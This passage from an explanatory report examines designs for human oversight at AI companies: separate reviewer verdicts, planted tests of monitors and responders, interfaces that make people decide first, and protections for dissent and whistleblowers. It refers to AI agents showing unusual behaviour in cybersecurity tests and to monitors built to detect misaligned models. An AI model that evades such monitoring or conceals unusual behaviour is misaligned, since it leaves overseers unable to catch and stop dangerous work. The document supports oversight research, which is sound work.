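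### Separate answers before discussion

Companies often add a second reviewer in the hope of catching what the first one misses. How well this works depends on whether the two judge separately. Suppose each misses 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. But if the second reviewer copies the first half the time, the share that both miss is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.12

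The company still pays two people, but three times as many faults get through.

To prevent copying, each reviewer can write down a verdict, their confidence in it and their reasons before seeing anyone else's. The group then sees all the answers at once before discussing them. This protects people who would otherwise give way to a senior colleague or a majority. It also records everyone's initial view, so an outsider can see who changed their mind and ask why.

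Asch's students conformed much less when they could answer in writing, and later work is consistent with this. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues paid 144 students to estimate facts about geography and crime several times. When students saw other people's estimates, their own estimates converged and they became more confident, but the group's estimates did not become more accurate. So an executive whose ten advisers agree should want to know whether they agreed before they talked.

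Keeping reviewers from conferring does not remove the blind spots they share. Suppose half of all faults are easy and half are hard, and each of two reviewers misses 5% of the easy ones and 35% of the hard ones. Each reviewer misses 20% overall. If their misses were independent, both would miss 4% of the faults, but they struggle with the same ones, so both miss 6.25%. Reviewers who rely on the same AI model for help are especially likely to share blind spots, so a company may gain more from a reviewer with different expertise than from another like the first.

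Collecting separate verdicts also doesn't combine the facts that different people hold, and groups often fail to combine them even when they talk. Li Lu and colleagues analysed 65 studies in 2012 and found that groups were about eight times less likely to find the right answer when the relevant information was split among members than when every member had all of it. OpenAI had this problem on July 7, when it restarted its cybersecurity tests without bringing together what its teams knew about the agents. Before a restart, a company could ask each team to write down its verdict and any unusual behaviour it had seen.

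卜淑情 describes a related process in OpenAI's September guidelines. After a team writes its argument that training is safe, a different employee writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses and independently assesses the risk, and the training team must respond. This makes objecting part of somebody's job. However, the dissenter starts from the argument for going ahead, which may shape their view of what matters. Sealed answers also do little good if managers can reopen only the alarming ones, as Anthropic did in its survey about Claude Opus 4.6.

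### Planted tests of vigilance

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for tools. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in 100 did. Someone overseeing a generally well-behaved agent may see a dangerous action far less often than one time in 100.

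Many airports respond to this problem with threat image projection. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners press a button if they spot it, and learn either way that it was a test. The airport can then estimate how often its screeners catch threats, and the screeners get regular feedback, which real bombs are too rare to provide. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped volunteers stay alert when targets became rare again.

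Screeners who score well on planted images may still fail against a real attacker. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover government testers had got banned items past US airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, although US airports had used threat image projection for years. The undercover tests also covered searches of passengers, so the two measures are not directly comparable, but the results show that planted images can leave much of a screener's job untested.

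AI companies already test their monitoring software in this way. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks among the ways the company evaluates its monitors. OpenAI's system has four automated layers before a person responds. A test that ended when the software raised an alarm would not show whether the person then stopped the work. However, some planted cases have also reached OpenAI's human reviewers.

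A company could test its responders by staging an incident and paging them without saying it was a drill. It would need many drills before drawing conclusions. If one responder makes the right decision in eight of ten drills, their true success rate could plausibly be from 49% to 94%. If a whole team gets 40 of 50 right, the range narrows to between 67% and 89%. The results are therefore better for judging how a company has organised the job than for ranking its employees.

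Drills can also backfire. If responders get a staged alarm every week and a real one every few years, they may assume that the next strange alarm is a drill and respond slowly. The company can reduce this risk by expecting a full response every time, including an actual pause. That makes each drill more disruptive, but it gives staff practice at stopping work when little is at stake.

### Interfaces that make people think first

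A reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may never form their own. A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts this habit as people decide, for example by making them answer before they see the AI's answer.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such features on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace, and a substitute for it, to reduce carbohydrates. A simulated AI that was right 75% of the time made suggestions. In the ordinary versions, people saw the suggestion and an explanation at once. In the think-first versions, they had to make a choice before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it. Some participants worked without the AI. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient to remove.

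| | No AI | Ordinary AI | Think-first AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the think-first versions recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by using the ordinary AI, without reducing overall accuracy. But people would still have done much better on those questions without any AI. There was no clear difference between the three features, so a simple delay may work about as well as a more elaborate design.

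Participants rated the think-first versions as more complex. They also wanted to use them slightly less (3.62 against 3.78 on a five-point scale), though that difference could have been chance. People who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a company that chooses an interface by customer satisfaction could pick one that makes its users less careful.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more on average. When the AI was wrong, these people chose the best replacement 11% of the time with the think-first versions and 2% with the ordinary ones. Other participants improved from 3% to 6%, which could have been chance. But both groups got much better at identifying the ingredient to remove.

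Later experiments support part of the result. In 2024 Ujué Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge defendants' guilt with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice did more harm when people saw it before making their own judgement. But a 2022 study of 19 veterinary radiologists, by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, suggests that committing to an answer first can make people stubborn as well as independent. Radiologists who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and found its advice less useful. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

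Asking the radiologists for an answer first did not slow them down, but a compulsory delay does add time. At 30 seconds per request, a user who gets 20 requests a day waits ten minutes, and one who gets 200 waits an hour and 40 minutes, probably while reading something else. The design therefore suits a few important decisions better than a stream of small ones. For example, before reading an agent's explanation, a responder could write down what the test should be doing and what would justify stopping it. No large AI company is publicly known to require this of its users or staff, and a company that sells agents on their speed has little reason to slow its customers down.

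### Protecting people who object

In December 1978 the captain of United Airlines Flight 173 circled near Portland, Oregon, while he dealt with a landing-gear problem. Other crew members mentioned that fuel was running low but did not insist that he land. The plane ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people.

Airlines developed crew resource management after accidents like this one. Junior crew practise stating a problem plainly, proposing what to do, and repeating themselves if the captain doesn't respond. Captains practise asking for objections and accepting them. The training is meant for people who have noticed a danger but are reluctant to challenge someone senior. It gives both sides a script, so an objection seems less like an insult.

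Crew resource management courses change how crews behave in training. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 accounts of these courses in 2001 and found that participants generally liked them, learned from them and behaved differently afterwards. The researchers could not establish that the courses made flying safer, partly because crashes are so rare.

Hospitals have better data on outcomes. In 2010 Julia Neily and colleagues compared 74 US veterans' hospitals that had trained their surgical teams in similar methods with 34 that had not yet done so. Deaths after surgery fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and 7% at the others. However, the trained hospitals started with a higher death rate (17 per 1,000 patients, against 15) and both groups ended at 14, so some of the trained hospitals' improvement may have been a return towards the average.

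Stop-work rules give every worker the authority to halt a job that seems unsafe, but that authority is of little use to workers whose colleagues have persuaded them that nothing is wrong. The companies drilling the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico had such rules in April 2010, when a pressure test gave abnormal results. Workers on the rig discussed the readings, settled on a mistaken explanation and carried on. The well blew out that night, and 11 people died.

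A veto is stronger than advice because the work cannot go ahead without the holder's agreement. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, proposes giving several groups within an AI company a veto each, along with a button to halt work in an emergency. It argues that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, where the engineers could only advise. That is plausible if Roger Boisjoly had held the veto, but Robert Lund gave way that night and might have done so even with a veto.

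OpenAI's September guidelines adopt part of this idea. According to 卜淑情, senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, must examine the safety argument for a training run, and any one of them can block it. The senior leader in charge of a run is also accountable for the safety argument and the response to any incident, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews. These people are still executives of the company that wants the run, and they do not include the on-call responder.

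Whistleblower laws protect employees who take a concern outside their normal chain of command. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees for reporting a danger or using contracts to silence them. It covers employees whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

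Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform officers and directors of reports every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their punishment, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. This helps with the main difficulty in cases like OpenAI's dismissals in October, which is that an employer can nearly always point to some other reason.

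The whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53 do not cover a programmer with no safety duties, though the state's general whistleblower law may help one who reports a legal violation. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not directly protect an employee's conversation with an outside assessor such as METR, even if the company invited the assessor.

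A company's own documents also affect what its employees can safely report, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its published framework. OpenAI's governance framework covers its released models and, in some cases, internal use where a model might get around oversight. An employee who reports a violation outside that scope has to meet the much higher standard of catastrophic danger.

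The AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the Act since August 2, 2026. The directive protects contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current employees, and they may report directly to a public authority. They can go public if the authority fails to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive protects reports of unlawful conduct, and a reckless experiment on an unreleased model may not break the Act. It also works through the national laws of EU countries, so it may be of little use to an engineer in San Francisco.

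Legal protection does not make reporting safe or common. In 2010, Alexander Dyck and colleagues published a study of 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies. Of the employees they could identify as whistleblowers, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their duties change significantly. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Neither SB 53 nor the EU directive offers such a reward.

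### How much carries over to AI companies

Nearly all this evidence comes from other industries or from volunteers in experiments. The table compares the designs by what they are meant to fix and how well researchers have tested them.

| Design | Failure addressed | Strength of evidence | Known use at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default to stop | Noticing a danger but not acting | Strong for everyday choices, weak for alarms | OpenAI's 30-minute rule and some automatic halts |
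| Independent choice and pay of auditors | Softening a report to please a client | Strong, from one large field experiment on pollution | Some unpaid assessments, but developers choose the assessors |
| Separate answers before discussion | Giving way to a group or superior | Good in laboratories, little from real safety decisions | Partial, in Anthropic's staff survey |
| Planted tests | Missing rare dangers | Good in laboratories, mixed in airports | OpenAI tests its monitors and has sent test cases to human reviewers |
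| Think-first interfaces | Accepting a machine's mistakes | Moderate, from several small experiments | None known |
| Protected dissent | Staying silent about a danger | Moderate for changes in behaviour, weak for fewer disasters | Vetoes and dissent reports at OpenAI, anonymous reporting at Anthropic |

The strongest evidence that changing people's incentives changed a real outcome comes from independent auditing. But auditing may be the hardest design to transfer to AI, because Gujarat's regulator could require plants to accept an auditor and could cut off their electricity if they polluted too much. Most AI overseers work for the developer, and the developer can weaken a voluntary arrangement once it becomes expensive. An AI company could adopt separate answers immediately at almost no cost, but the evidence for them is weaker.

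AI also changes faster than cotton mills or aircraft do. Auditors in Gujarat measured the same pollutants for two years, and pilots can practise for emergencies that earlier pilots faced. A drill based on last year's AI model may train responders to look for behaviour that the next model no longer shows. Designs that don't depend on predicting the danger, such as collecting answers separately and halting automatically when an alarm goes unanswered, should stay useful longer than a fixed set of planted tests.

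Large AI companies also make too few major decisions for anyone to measure whether a design prevents bad ones. If 10% of releases would be harmful under the current arrangements and a new design would halve that, researchers would need about 430 releases under each arrangement for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the industry made 20 comparable releases a year, the study would take 43 years. Disasters are much rarer than one release in ten, so detecting a similar reduction in them would take even longer.

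Alarms and approval requests are far more common, so companies could test designs on those within months. They could randomly assign some research teams to automatic halts and others to the existing procedure, stage the same incidents for both, and record how often work stopped and for how long. For release decisions, they could give past cases to groups of evaluators, have members of half the groups write down their own answers before talking, and compare all the groups' decisions with what later happened.
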